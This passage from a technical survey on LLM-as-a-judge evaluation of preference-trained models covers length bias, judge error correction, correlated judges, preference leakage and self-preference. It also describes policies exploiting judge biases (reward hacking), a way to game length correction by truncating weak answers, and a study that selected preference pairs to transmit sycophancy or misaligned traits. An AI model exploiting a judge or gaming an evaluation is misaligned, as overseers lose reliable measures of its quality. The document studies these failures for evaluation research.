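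Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, proposed a correction. It estimates what the win-rate would be if the policy's responses were as long as the baseline's. They fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference for the policy's response:

$$\sigma\Big(a + \phi\,\tanh\frac{\Delta L}{s} + c\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

Here $a$ is the policy's general advantage over the baseline, $\Delta L$ is the difference in length, $s$ is its standard deviation, and $\phi$ measures how strongly length affects the judge. The tanh function levels off, so extra length has less and less effect. The number $\gamma_x$ describes how hard the instruction is for the baseline, and $c$ describes how the policy's advantage changes with that difficulty. The corrected win-rate is the fitted regression's average prediction over all instructions, with the length term set to zero.

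For an instruction where $a = 0.2$, $\phi = 0.8$ and the instruction term is zero, the regression predicts that a policy response one standard deviation longer than the baseline's wins 69% of the time. Without the length term, it predicts 55%.

The formula keeps two useful properties of a win-rate. A model compared with itself scores 50%, and swapping the policy and the baseline turns a score of 55% into 45%. To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues asked several models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible:

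| Model | Raw: concise | Raw: standard | Raw: detailed | Controlled: concise | Controlled: standard | Controlled: detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-1106 (the baseline) | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 13.7% | 18.3% | 24.6% | 23.0% | 23.7% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4-0613 | 9.4% | 15.8% | 23.2% | 21.6% | 30.2% | 33.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% | 9.2% | 12.8% | 15.8% | 19.3% | 22.0% |

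The correction works very well for the first two models and less well for the others. GPT-4-0613 still gains 12 points from giving detailed rather than concise answers, down from 14. Dubois and colleagues measured the variation relative to the scores, and by that measure it did shrink. Some of the remaining difference may be deserved, since a model told to be concise can leave out something useful.

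Length control raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. The comparison covers only 38 models, and a bootstrap test gives a p-value of 0.07, so the improvement isn't certain. The models that dropped most in rank were open models trained with RLHF, whose training may have exploited the judge's preference for length. An online DPO policy trained on a length-biased judge's labels could drop in rank for the same reason.

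A developer could try to exploit the length correction by having a model cut off its answers to questions it handles badly. The model's losses would then coincide with short responses, and the regression might attribute those losses to length. Dubois and colleagues reduce this risk by penalizing large values of $\phi$, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model first.

Length control can also be unreliable for trained policies. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, a 2024 paper on preference training, points out that the regression needs both long and short responses from a model to separate the effect of length from that of quality. AlpacaEval doesn't check for this. If a policy almost always writes more than the baseline, the regression's estimate for equal lengths is an extrapolation. The paper suggests prompting such a model for shorter or longer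 answers to supply the missing lengths. Lanchantin and colleagues' online policies could plausibly have this problem, since their responses generally grew longer as training exploited the reward model's length bias.

The correction also adjusts only for length. If a judge favors bullet points or a confident tone too strongly, that bias stays in the length-controlled win-rate unless someone adds a term for it.

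### Arena-Hard

Many papers report a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, in which a judge also compares a model's responses with those of a fixed baseline. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) describes the automated pipeline behind it, which selects prompts from crowdsourced data according to seven qualities that make a prompt demanding. The developers wanted to separate models of similar strength with confidence, which is hard to do with easy prompts because most models answer them well.

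They report 98.6% agreement with Chatbot Arena's rankings at a cost of $20 per evaluation. That figure measures agreement on the order of many different models, so it doesn't mean that 98.6% of the judge's verdicts are right or that a score of 60% is close to the human win-rate. The ranked models also come mostly from different developers and differ widely in ability, whereas a developer comparing two checkpoints of one policy needs to detect small differences.

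AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard can rank the same two models differently, even with the same judge, because they use different prompts. With GPT-4o as the judge, Lanchantin and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter online DPO policy had a length-controlled win-rate of 62.8% on AlpacaEval, compared with 43.5% for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On Arena-Hard, the Llama model was ahead by 56.4% to 50.4%.

### When two judges disagree

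Lanchantin and colleagues' results with two judges, GPT-4-1106 and GPT-4o, show how much a win-rate can depend on the judge, but their paper labels the results inconsistently. The main table gives the online DPO policy's AlpacaEval win-rate under GPT-4o as 60.1%, while a later table gives 62.8%, which the main table lists under Arena-Hard. The main table's two middle columns are probably swapped, because each also has the style of error estimate that the paper uses for the other benchmark. However, the average improvement stated in the text fits the labels as printed. The version dated September 2, 2025 still contains the conflicting tables.

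Here are the results with the two columns swapped. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that rewards responses for scoring above their group's average.

| Model | AlpacaEval, GPT-4-1106 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4-1106 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3% | 32.0% | 21.3% | 27.8% |
| Offline DPO | 53.2% | 39.4% | 38.3% | 38.2% |
| Online DPO | 83.1% | 62.8% | 60.1% | 50.4% |
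| GRPO | 75.2% | 59.1% | 55.0% | 54.3% |

The GPT-4o figures in the first section's table follow the printed labels. If the columns are swapped, the semi-online figures should be 61.1% for $s = 10$ and 58.5% for $s = 5$.

The two judges differ by 20 points on online DPO's AlpacaEval win-rate, or by 23 points with the printed labels. At least one judge must therefore be off by 10 points or more from the win-rate people would give that policy. Bias toward its own writing doesn't explain GPT-4-1106's higher figure, because that model wrote the baseline responses, and favoring them would have lowered the policy's score.

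GPT-4o gives the starting model higher scores than GPT-4-1106 does on both benchmarks and gives the online DPO policy lower ones, so it isn't simply the stricter judge. Online DPO added 56 points on AlpacaEval when GPT-4-1106 was the judge and 31 when GPT-4o was. Training must have changed the responses in ways that GPT-4-1106 favors more than GPT-4o does. The win-rates alone can't show whether those changes were improvements that GPT-4o missed or surface features that GPT-4-1106 overrated.

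Both judges scored online DPO above offline DPO, and offline DPO above the starting model, so those conclusions are fairly safe. The comparison between online DPO and GRPO is closer, and its result depends on the judge. On Arena-Hard, online DPO leads GRPO by 5 points under GPT-4-1106 but trails it by 4 under GPT-4o. The 95% confidence intervals don't overlap under either judge, so sampling error is an unlikely explanation. The disagreement also appears with the labels as printed. A paper that used only one of these judges would have reached a clear conclusion about the two training methods that the other judge's scores contradict.

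### Correcting for the judge's errors

Researchers can use human labels to correct a win-rate for the judge's mistakes. The method dates from 1978, when Rogan and Gladen used it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to LLM judges.

Let $\theta$ be the true win-rate, meaning the share of comparisons in which people prefer the policy's response. Let $q_1$ be the judge's accuracy on the policy's true wins, and $q_0$ its accuracy on the true losses. The judge reports a win when it correctly recognizes a true win or mistakes a true loss for one, so the win-rate it reports is, on average,

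$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

Collecting the terms with $\theta$ gives $p = \theta(q_0+q_1-1) + 1 - q_0$, and solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

Suppose the judge reports a win-rate of 60% and is right 75% of the time on both wins and losses. The true win-rate is then (0.60 + 0.75 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.75 − 1) = 0.35 / 0.50, or 70%. The reported figure is closer to 50% because the policy won more often than it lost, so the judge mislabeled more wins than losses.

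When the judge is more accurate on one kind of comparison, the bias can go the other way. For example, a judge might recognize 90% of the policy's wins but only 70% of its losses, perhaps because it favors the policy's style. A reported win-rate of 60% then corresponds to a true win-rate of (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60, or 50%, which means no improvement. This judge overstates the policy's win-rate even though its average accuracy is higher, at 80% instead of 75%, so an accuracy figure alone isn't enough to interpret a win-rate.

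The denominator, $q_0+q_1-1$, is Youden's $J$. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Dividing by a small $J$ magnifies every error in the other quantities.

### How uncertain the corrected figure is

Researchers have to estimate $q_0$ and $q_1$ from a calibration set, a sample of comparisons that both people and the judge have decided. Lee, Zeng and colleagues combine the uncertainty from the test and the calibration set in one formula. With $n$ test comparisons, $m_1$ calibration comparisons that the policy truly won and $m_0$ that it truly lost, the variance of the corrected win-rate is approximately

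$$\frac{1}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right]$$

The first term in the brackets comes from the test, and the other two come from uncertainty about the judge's accuracy. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard deviations to each side of the estimate. The full method also adjusts the counts slightly so that the interval works with small samples.

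In the example with a 75% accurate judge, suppose there are 500 test comparisons and 100 calibration comparisons of each kind. The corrected win-rate is 70%, give or take about 16 points. The uncorrected 60% had a margin of only about 4 points, but that margin was for the win-rate according to the judge, not the true win-rate. Unlimited test prompts would reduce the corrected margin only to about 13 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the calibration set.

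The split of calibration labels between wins and losses also matters. If the policy wins most comparisons, $q_1$ affects the result more, so it makes sense to label more true wins. Lee, Zeng and colleagues use a small pilot set to choose the split.

A test of the method used Chatbot Arena votes for six models, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and 10% of the human labels for calibration. The raw win-rates were biased for all six models, and the correction brought the average bias close to zero. Between 95% and 99% of the confidence intervals contained the true win-rate, depending on the model. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to settle most comparisons between similar training methods.

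An alternative is to skip the judge and have people decide 200 randomly chosen comparisons. If the policy won 70% of them, the margin of error would be about 6 points, compared with 16 points when the 200 labels are used for calibration. Lee, Zeng and colleagues work out when calibration is the better use of labels. If a judge is equally accurate on wins and losses, it must be at least 85% accurate when the true win-rate is 50%, and about 87% accurate when it is 70%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, where the human preferences were easier to predict.

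Prediction-powered inference uses the labels differently. It starts from the human win-rate on the calibration set and adjusts it with the judge's verdicts. In a refined version called PPI++, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \bar z + \lambda\,(p_{\text{test}} - p_{\text{cal}})$$

where $\bar z$ is the human win-rate on the calibration set, and $p_{\text{cal}}$ and $p_{\text{test}}$ are the judge's win-rates on the calibration and test sets. Suppose people prefer the policy in 66% of the calibration comparisons, while the judge reports 57% there and 60% on the test set. The calibration prompts were apparently a little harder for the policy, so the estimate should go up. The weight $\lambda$ depends on how informative the judge is. For the 75% accurate judge it is about 0.44, which gives an estimate of 67.3%.

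If the judge is useless, $\lambda$ falls to zero and the estimate uses only the human labels, so a bad judge does little harm. The gain from a mediocre judge is also small. With 200 human labels and a very large test set, the 75% accurate judge would reduce the margin from 6.4 points to 5.6, about as much as 56 more human labels would.

### A 70% accurate judge and a 95% win-rate

The correction assumes that $q_0$ and $q_1$ are the same in the test as in the calibration set. Guo and colleagues' results show how badly this assumption can fail. Gemini Pro's labels matched human preferences on 69.33% of summary comparisons. If its accuracy were 69.33% on both true wins and true losses, the measured win-rate could not exceed 69.33%, even for a policy that always wins. Yet the measured win-rate for online DPO against the SFT model was 95.24%, which the formula corrects to an impossible 167%.

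Since $p$ is a weighted average of $q_1$ and $1-q_0$, at least one of the two must have been 95% or more. So Gemini Pro either labeled nearly all of the policy's wins correctly, which would make the reported win-rate roughly right, or counted nearly all of the policy's losses as wins, which would make that win-rate worthless.

The agreement figure can't distinguish these cases. It comes from a dataset in which the policy generated neither response, so it gives a single rate for all pairs instead of separate accuracies for the policy's wins and losses.

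Easier comparisons could account for much of the gap. Suppose a judge is right on 60% of close pairs and 97% of clear ones. On a dataset where three quarters of the pairs are close, it agrees with people 69% of the time. If the policy clearly wins 95% of its test comparisons and the rest are close pairs that could go either way, the win-rate measured with the same judge is about 95%.

Noise in the human labels also makes a judge look less accurate than it is. By the rough estimate given earlier, a judge that agrees with one annotator on 70% of pairs might match the majority on 80%. Correcting a reported win-rate of 60% gives 67% if we use an accuracy of 80%, and 75% if we use 70%, so calibrating against single annotators can overstate an improvement. Lee, Zeng and colleagues avoid the issue by assuming that people agree or have a fixed way to settle disagreements, which in practice means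 collecting several votes per comparison.

A worse possibility is that training changed the responses. Online DPO repeatedly rewards whatever the labeling judge prefers, and an evaluating judge may share some of those preferences. The policy's responses could then contain more features that mislead the evaluating judge, which would raise $q_1$ and lower $q_0$. A calibration set of older responses wouldn't reveal these changes.

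Guo and colleagues' human evaluation suggests that Gemini Pro's win-rate was close to the human one, at least on a related comparison. Gemini Pro gave online DPO a win-rate of 82.12% against offline DPO on summaries, while the human votes give 78.0% if ties count as half a win. People didn't compare online DPO directly with the SFT model, so there is no human win-rate to compare with the 95.24%.

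The safest calibration set is a random sample of the test comparisons, with the trained policy's own responses, the same baseline, and the same judge and prompt. Such a sample has about the same mix of easy and hard pairs as the test, and any feature that misleads the judge appears about equally often in both. Labeled comparisons from an earlier checkpoint or a public dataset may differ from the test in either respect.

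### Sharing one calibration set between models

Labeling new comparisons for every policy is expensive, and a developer may want to evaluate dozens of checkpoints. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that their correction can, in principle, reuse one estimate of $q_0$ and $q_1$ for all of them. It still works if a new policy has a different true win-rate from the one in the calibration set, provided the judge's accuracy on true wins and true losses stays the same. Prediction-powered inference becomes biased in that situation because it relies on the calibration and test sets having the same true win-rate.

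Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested whether the condition holds. Two language models read the reasoning of two other models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on multiple-choice questions and judged whether it led to the right answers, without seeing the final answers. Because the questions have known answers, Fiedler could calculate the judges' exact error rates on this set.

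On biology questions, Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct reasoning but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's. It was poor at spotting wrong reasoning from either model, with accuracies of 39.5% and 34.8%. Gemma 3 was really the more accurate of the two, by 4.8 percentage points. The table gives the estimates of that difference, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses:

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
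|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Correction with Qwen's error rates for both models | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Correction with each model's own error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++ with each model's own labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

Raw verdicts put the wrong model ahead, and correcting both models with the same error rates made the error about 2.2 times as large with Mistral Large as judge and 1.6 times as large with Gemma 4. When two models share error rates, the correction divides the difference between their raw scores by $J$. A $J$ of 0.38 therefore multiplies both the real difference and any bias by about 2.6. Using each model's own error rates removed the false confidence but left intervals too wide to be useful. PPI++ was the only method to put the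 right model ahead, though it overstated the lead. Chance may be part of the reason, since all the estimates depend on the same split of questions into calibration and test sets.

Biology was an extreme case that anyone checking the judges' error rates would have noticed. The problem was harder to notice in mathematics, where the judges were more accurate and the difference in $J$ between the two models was small enough to be due to chance. The true difference between the models was only 0.3 points, but sharing the calibration gave Qwen a lead of 8.9 points with Mistral Large as judge and 5.7 with Gemma 4, and neither confidence interval included zero. PPI++ gave Qwen a lead of less than one point with either judge, well within its margin of error.

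Fiedler's judges graded one response at a time, but the same equation applies to win-rates. In online DPO, the correction can mislead if the judge's accuracy changes during training. Suppose an early checkpoint has a true win-rate of 70% against the SFT model, and the judge is 75% accurate on both wins and losses. The judged win-rate is 60%, which the equation corrects to 70%. Later the policy picks up a habit that the judge overrates, so the judge's accuracy on true losses falls to 55%, while the true win-rate stays at 70%. The judged win-rate rises to 66%, and correcting it with the old calibration gives 82%. The true win-rate hasn't changed, but the raw figure has risen by 6 points and the corrected figure by 12.

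Fiedler recommends reporting $q_0$, $q_1$ and $J$ for each model, with confidence intervals, and stating whether the models shared a calibration set. When $J$ is low or differs clearly between models, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim, because switching to another correction may not help. For a series of checkpoints, one compromise would be to label a small sample from only the first and last. If the judge's accuracy has changed between them, the old calibration no longer applies, and a rise in the corrected win-rate could come entirely from the judge's errors.

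## When the labeling and evaluating judges are the same or related

Online DPO trains a policy to win comparisons under the labeling judge, so later wins under that same judge are weak evidence of quality. A different evaluator can provide better evidence, but only if it doesn't share too many of the labeling judge's errors. The evaluator can be related to the labeling judge in several ways, or it can be human:

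| Evaluator | What a rising win-rate shows |
|---|---|
| The labeling judge itself | The optimization is working |
| Another model from the same family | The gain isn't specific to one model, but may depend on preferences the family shares |
| A model from a different family | A separately developed model also prefers the new responses, though both judges may be making the same errors |
| People | People like the raters prefer the new responses on these prompts |

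### Evaluating with the labeling judge

A same-judge win-rate is a useful check on training, because if it doesn't rise, the policy isn't learning the preferences in the labels. It can also be used to compare two ways of optimizing for one judge, as in Oh and colleagues' experiments. But it is evidence of quality only if the judge remains accurate on the policy's new responses.

Testing on new prompts doesn't make the evaluating judge independent of the labeling judge. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) describes a policy trained by reinforcement learning on scores from an LLM judge, which graded each response using a rubric and a source document. The same judge then scored responses to held-out examples. Scores rose on both the training and held-out examples, which suggests that the policy hadn't just learned the training prompts. However, a flaw in the judge could raise both sets of scores, and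 the researchers had not yet compared its verdicts with those of people or other judges.

A policy's scores from its training judge can rise while its quality falls. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), every policy trained with a Qwen3-1.7B judge eventually scored very highly under that judge. But their scores from the gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, fell as training continued, and fell most when the training judge gave verdicts without reasoning first.

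### Related and partly separate evaluators

A larger evaluator from the same model family as the labeling judge may be more accurate but still not independent of it. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) used either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or GPT-OSS-20B as the training judge and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the evaluator. If the policy trained with GPT-OSS-20B scores higher, its judge may have given better feedback, or the two GPT-OSS models may share preferences that the Qwen model lacks. Both of Guo and colleagues' judges also came from the same developer, Google.

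An evaluation can also be only partly separate from training. *ZOOWORK-SHOPRANKER* (Xue, Liu and Hu, 2026) trained models to rank shopping results using preferences labeled by LLM judges. Three judges from different families labeled its benchmark, and one of them, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had supplied no training labels. Judges could abstain, however, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave a firm verdict on only 66% of the benchmark's pairs, so the labels on the rest came entirely from families that had also labeled the training data.

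### The argument for a separate evaluator

The case for using a different judge has four premises:

1. The labeling judge makes some consistent errors.
2. Training moves the policy toward responses that benefit from those errors.
3. The labeling judge would count those responses as wins when evaluating the policy.
4. A second judge doesn't make the same errors.

If all four premises hold, the second judge's win-rate excludes gains that came from misleading the first judge. The length and style biases described earlier support the first premise, and the analysis of the DPO loss supports the second. The third follows if the judge and its prompt stay the same. The fourth is the least certain, because a different model can make the same errors.

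Suppose the labeling judge prefers the policy's response in all ten test comparisons but is wrong about three of them, so the true win-rate is 70%. Each of two possible evaluators is also right on seven of the ten. In the table, ✓ marks a correct verdict and ✗ a wrong one.

| Judge | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6–10 | Reported win-rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeling judge | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | all ✓ | 100% |
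| Evaluator A | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | all ✓ | 80% |
| Evaluator B | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | all ✓ | 60% |

Evaluator A shares two of the labeling judge's three errors and overstates the win-rate. Evaluator B shares one, about what chance would produce, and understates the win-rate because its other errors turn true wins into losses. Both are off by ten points, but errors like Evaluator B's are less likely to create a false improvement. When a policy is no better than the baseline, a judge will give it a win-rate of about 50% if the judge's errors are unrelated to the labeling judge's and equally common on wins and losses, but a judge that shares the labeling judge's errors can give a much higher one.

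Agreement between judges is therefore a poor reason to trust an evaluator. Evaluators A and B are equally accurate, but A agrees with the labeling judge on eight of the ten comparisons and B on only six.

### How much judges' errors overlap

The correlation between two judges' errors can measure this overlap. It is 1 if the judges are wrong on exactly the same comparisons and 0 if their errors are unrelated. In the example, the correlation with the labeling judge is 0.52 for Evaluator A and 0.05 for Evaluator B.

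*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this correlation for nine language models from seven families. The average was 0.39 on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority of 100 human labels as the correct answer. It was 0.44 on 1,000 response pairs from RewardBench. Typical pairs of real judges were therefore closer to Evaluator A than to Evaluator B.

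Kohli converts the average correlation $\bar\phi$ among $k$ judges into an equivalent number of independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

On RewardBench, nine judges were equivalent to about 2.0 independent votes. By the same formula, two judges with a correlation of 0.44 are equivalent to about 1.4. A majority vote of all nine was right on 92.7% of the RewardBench pairs, and the best single judge on 95.5%.

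Choosing judges from different families helped only a little on the sentence questions, where the average correlation was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different families and had a correlation of 0.60. Family mattered more on RewardBench, where the difference was 0.11. Kohli estimates that questions that are hard for every judge explain only 13% to 34% of the accuracy the panels lost because their judges were not independent.

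These correlations come from fixed texts that nobody had optimized for any of the judges. In online DPO, the policy may learn to exploit errors peculiar to the labeling judge, such as overrating an odd phrase, and a judge from another family might easily reject the resulting responses. If the policy exploits a preference for long or confident answers that many judges share, evaluating with another family's judge may not help much. The next section describes policies that mislead judges they were not trained on.

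### Preference leakage

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, studied a bias that arises when the model that generates training data is related to the judge. They count the two as related if they are the same model, if one inherits from the other through fine-tuning or training on its outputs, or if they belong to the same model family.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each generated responses to 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of a smaller student model on each set of responses, then used the same three models to judge the students against one another on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

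Their measure tests whether each teacher favors its own student more than another teacher does. Let $w_A(a)$ be the win-rate that judge A gives its student $a$ against judge B's student $b$, and $w_B(a)$ the win-rate that judge B gives the same student. The excess for student $a$ is

$$e_a = \frac{w_A(a)-m_a}{m_a}, \qquad m_a = \frac{w_A(a)+w_B(a)}{2}$$

The preference leakage score is the average of $e_a$ and the corresponding $e_b$. For example, if each judge gives its own student a 60% win-rate and the other student 40%, the average for each student is 50%, and the score is 10/50, or 20%. The table gives scores for Mistral-7B students, with models related to GPT-4o and Gemini as the judges:

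| Relation between data generator and judge | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's outputs, same prompts reused | 19.3% |
| Generator trained on the judge's outputs, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

These figures are for students that imitated a teacher's text. Li and colleagues also ran a version closer to online DPO, in which students first learned from human-written examples. Each teacher then labeled pairs of sampled responses, and the students trained on those labels with DPO. The score was 5.2%, which for evenly matched students would correspond to a win rate of about 52.6% for each judge's own student. Students seem to pick up much less of a judge's style from its labels than from its writing, though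 this was a single round of training, and they might pick up more over a long online run.

The score doesn't show which judge is right, because it involves no human labels. Two judges could each favor their own students because their standards are different but reasonable. But much of the effect seems to come from style. When another model rewrote the responses to remove distinctive style while keeping the content, the score for one pair of teachers fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

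A low score also doesn't rule out a bias that both judges share. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 had scores close to zero when the researchers compared the two judges' students. This could mean that neither judge was biased, or that each rated the other's style about as highly as its own.

### Self-preference and difficult examples

Self-preference is a judge's bias toward responses it wrote. Preference leakage is a bias toward responses from a different model that learned from the judge or a related model. The two seem to work differently, since Li and colleagues found that judges couldn't reliably recognize their student models' responses. In online DPO, the policy and the judge are usually different models, so self-preference matters mainly when the judge wrote the baseline responses, as in AlpacaEval.

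Self-preference is hard to measure because a judge that got a question wrong may choose its own answer only because it can't tell which answer is right. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) controls for this by replacing the judge's losing response with another model's losing response to the same question and having the judge compare it with the same better response. Only the difference between the two results counts as self-preference.

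Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, gave its own inferior AlpacaEval responses a 39.1% chance of being better and other models' inferior responses about 32%, which leaves 6.8 points of self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies with this control, using 37,448 comparisons. On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods had measured.

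Judges differ widely around this average. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B's self-preference fell from 62.0 points to 19.3, which is still substantial, although that figure is based on only 50 questions. GPT-4 gave less credit to its own inferior news summaries than to other models' inferior summaries. The control is imperfect because two losing responses may not be equally bad. On open-ended tasks, other language models decided which response was worse, so errors in their labels could affect the result.

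*K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) measured self-preference on more recent models. Nine models worked on 178 real scientific requests, and three judges scored every result from 0 to 10 without being told which model had produced it. Two of the judges, gpt-5.6-sol and grok-4.5, were also among the nine models.

The researchers took the gap between a judge's average score for its own work and its average score for other models' work. They then subtracted the same gap in the other two judges' scores, to adjust for the judge's strictness and for how highly the others rate its work. The result was +0.83 points for gpt-5.6-sol and +0.11 for grok-4.5.

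gpt-5.6-sol appears to have favored itself relative to the other models, although its raw score for its own work doesn't show this. It gave itself 7.90, slightly less than the 8.01 and 8.20 it received from the other judges, but it scored the other eight models about one point lower than those judges did. For example, it gave claude-opus-5 only 6.40, compared with their 8.15 and 8.29. It was the only judge to rank itself first, and it ranked the related model gpt-5.6-luna second, while the others ranked that model fourth.

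Brueckner and colleagues had no human scores to show which judge was right, so gpt-5.6-sol may have detected real faults that the other judges missed. Unlike Roytburg and colleagues, they also didn't control for difficult examples. Even so, the adjusted bias was about twice gpt-5.6-sol's 0.42-point lead over claude-opus-5 in the combined scores, enough to leave the top ranking in doubt.

### Hidden traits in labels and scores

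A judge might also pass on traits unrelated to response quality. Earlier research on subliminal learning found that a student model can pick up a teacher's preference, such as a favorite animal, by training on number sequences the teacher wrote. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether preference labels alone could pass on such traits.

The student wrote five number sequences for each prompt. The judge was a copy of the same Qwen 2.5 7B model, with an instruction saying it loved a particular animal. The researchers measured how much this instruction raised the probability the judge assigned to each sequence. They marked the sequence with the largest increase as preferred and the one with the smallest as rejected. They then used DPO to train one student on these labels and another on the reversed labels. The first student gave the target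 animal a higher probability on 82% of test questions for cats and 96% for lions, but only 52% for pandas.

The effect depended on reading the judge's internal probabilities under two different instructions. When the instructed judge compared two sequences in one prompt, as an ordinary LLM judge does, those figures fell to 0%, 12% and 34%. All are below 50%, so the student trained on the reversed labels usually favored the animal more. A second round of DPO with the original method also produced weaker effects than the first for all three animals, so there is little reason to expect the trait to build up steadily over an online run.

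*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, October 2026) tested a single judge's scores as the reward, without subtracting a neutral judge's scores. It used GRPO to train small Llama and Qwen students that wrote only numbers or invented words. Each judge was the student's own base model, instructed or fine-tuned to prefer a particular animal, and its score was the probability it assigned to the student's text. Kim and Choi paired each run with one whose judge preferred a different animal, then compared how the two students' preferences changed.

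They tested 46 valid combinations of student, judge type, kind of text and animal pair. The preference clearly moved toward the judge's animal in 17 of them. It also moved that way in one more, but narrowly missed the main statistical threshold. The effects were small. Typically, the relative probability of the two animals' names differed by about 7% between the paired students. The animals that students actually named changed in only two combinations, and neither change was significant after correcting for the number of tests.

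None of the 46 combinations with judges from the other model family showed a clear effect. Neither did any of the 16 tests with larger, 8-billion-parameter judges, even when the judge came from the student's own family. Kim and Choi explain that each judge expressed its preference through different texts, and the texts another model favored didn't push the student in the right direction. They also caution that failing to detect an effect doesn't show that there is none.

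The results apply only indirectly to online DPO, where the labeling judge is usually a different model from the policy and compares ordinary answers. But when Kim and Choi replaced the scores with ranks in two combinations, they found no detectable change in the effect. The order of the responses, which is all that a DPO label records, was enough to transmit the trait.

Using a different model family may not always prevent such transfer. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used a small OLMo model to score 740,000 existing preference pairs, then selected 25,000 of them to convey either sycophancy or misaligned behavior. DPO on the selected pairs strengthened the target trait in the OLMo model and in four unrelated models. The trait came from deliberately selecting pairs from a large pool, whereas an ordinary labeling judge only labels the pairs it receives.

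A separate evaluator might not reveal a hidden trait, because a policy can acquire one without giving worse answers to the test prompts. Detecting the trait requires questions about it.

### Re-scoring the same responses

Developers can test for circular evaluation with little extra work by saving the policy and baseline responses and having judges from other model families compare the same pairs. Because the responses stay the same, any change in the win-rate comes from the judges, not from new samples.

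Wu, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*, used this test for prompt optimization, which changes a model's instructions instead of its weights. Llama 3.3 had guided their method's search for better prompts and also scored the results. They sampled ten prompts found by their method and ten found by a rival one, then had four other models score the saved answers from 1 to 5, using reference answers:

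| Judge | Their method | Rival method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (original judge) | 4.68 | 4.50 | 0.18 |
| Mistral Large | 4.61 | 4.49 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o | 4.60 | 4.41 | 0.19 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.45 | 4.25 | 0.20 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 4.58 | 4.49 | 0.09 |

Their method stayed ahead under every judge, so a preference peculiar to Llama 3.3 can't explain the whole lead. However, the lead under Claude 4.5 Sonnet was only half as large. The judges could also share a bias toward the method's answers, which is realistic given the correlations Kohli found.

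Wu and colleagues also asked ten people to compare answers from the two methods on 20 examples. On average, 87% of them agreed with Llama 3.3's choice. The researchers chose only examples where Llama 3.3 gave the two answers different scores, so the result doesn't cover differences that Llama 3.3 missed. Reference answers also made the judges' task easier than in most win-rate tests, where judges have to decide for themselves what a good answer is.

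A policy's lead can shrink under new judges even if the policy didn't exploit its labeling judge. In the earlier example, Evaluator B measured a true win-rate of 70% as 60% because of its own unrelated errors. Re-scoring a second policy with the new judges helps if that policy had a similar win-rate under the labeling judge but never trained on its preferences. If only the online DPO policy's win-rate falls sharply, exploitation is a more likely explanation. If neither win-rate falls, the judges may still share an error, and people would need to compare some of the responses to find out.

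## How training against a judge can raise its score and lower quality

Over-optimization is further training that raises the labeling judge's score while true quality stalls or falls. Many papers call it reward hacking. The labeling judge's scores can't reveal it, so much of the evidence comes from experiments that use a second, stronger judge's preferences as the ground truth.

### Over-optimization and three similar problems

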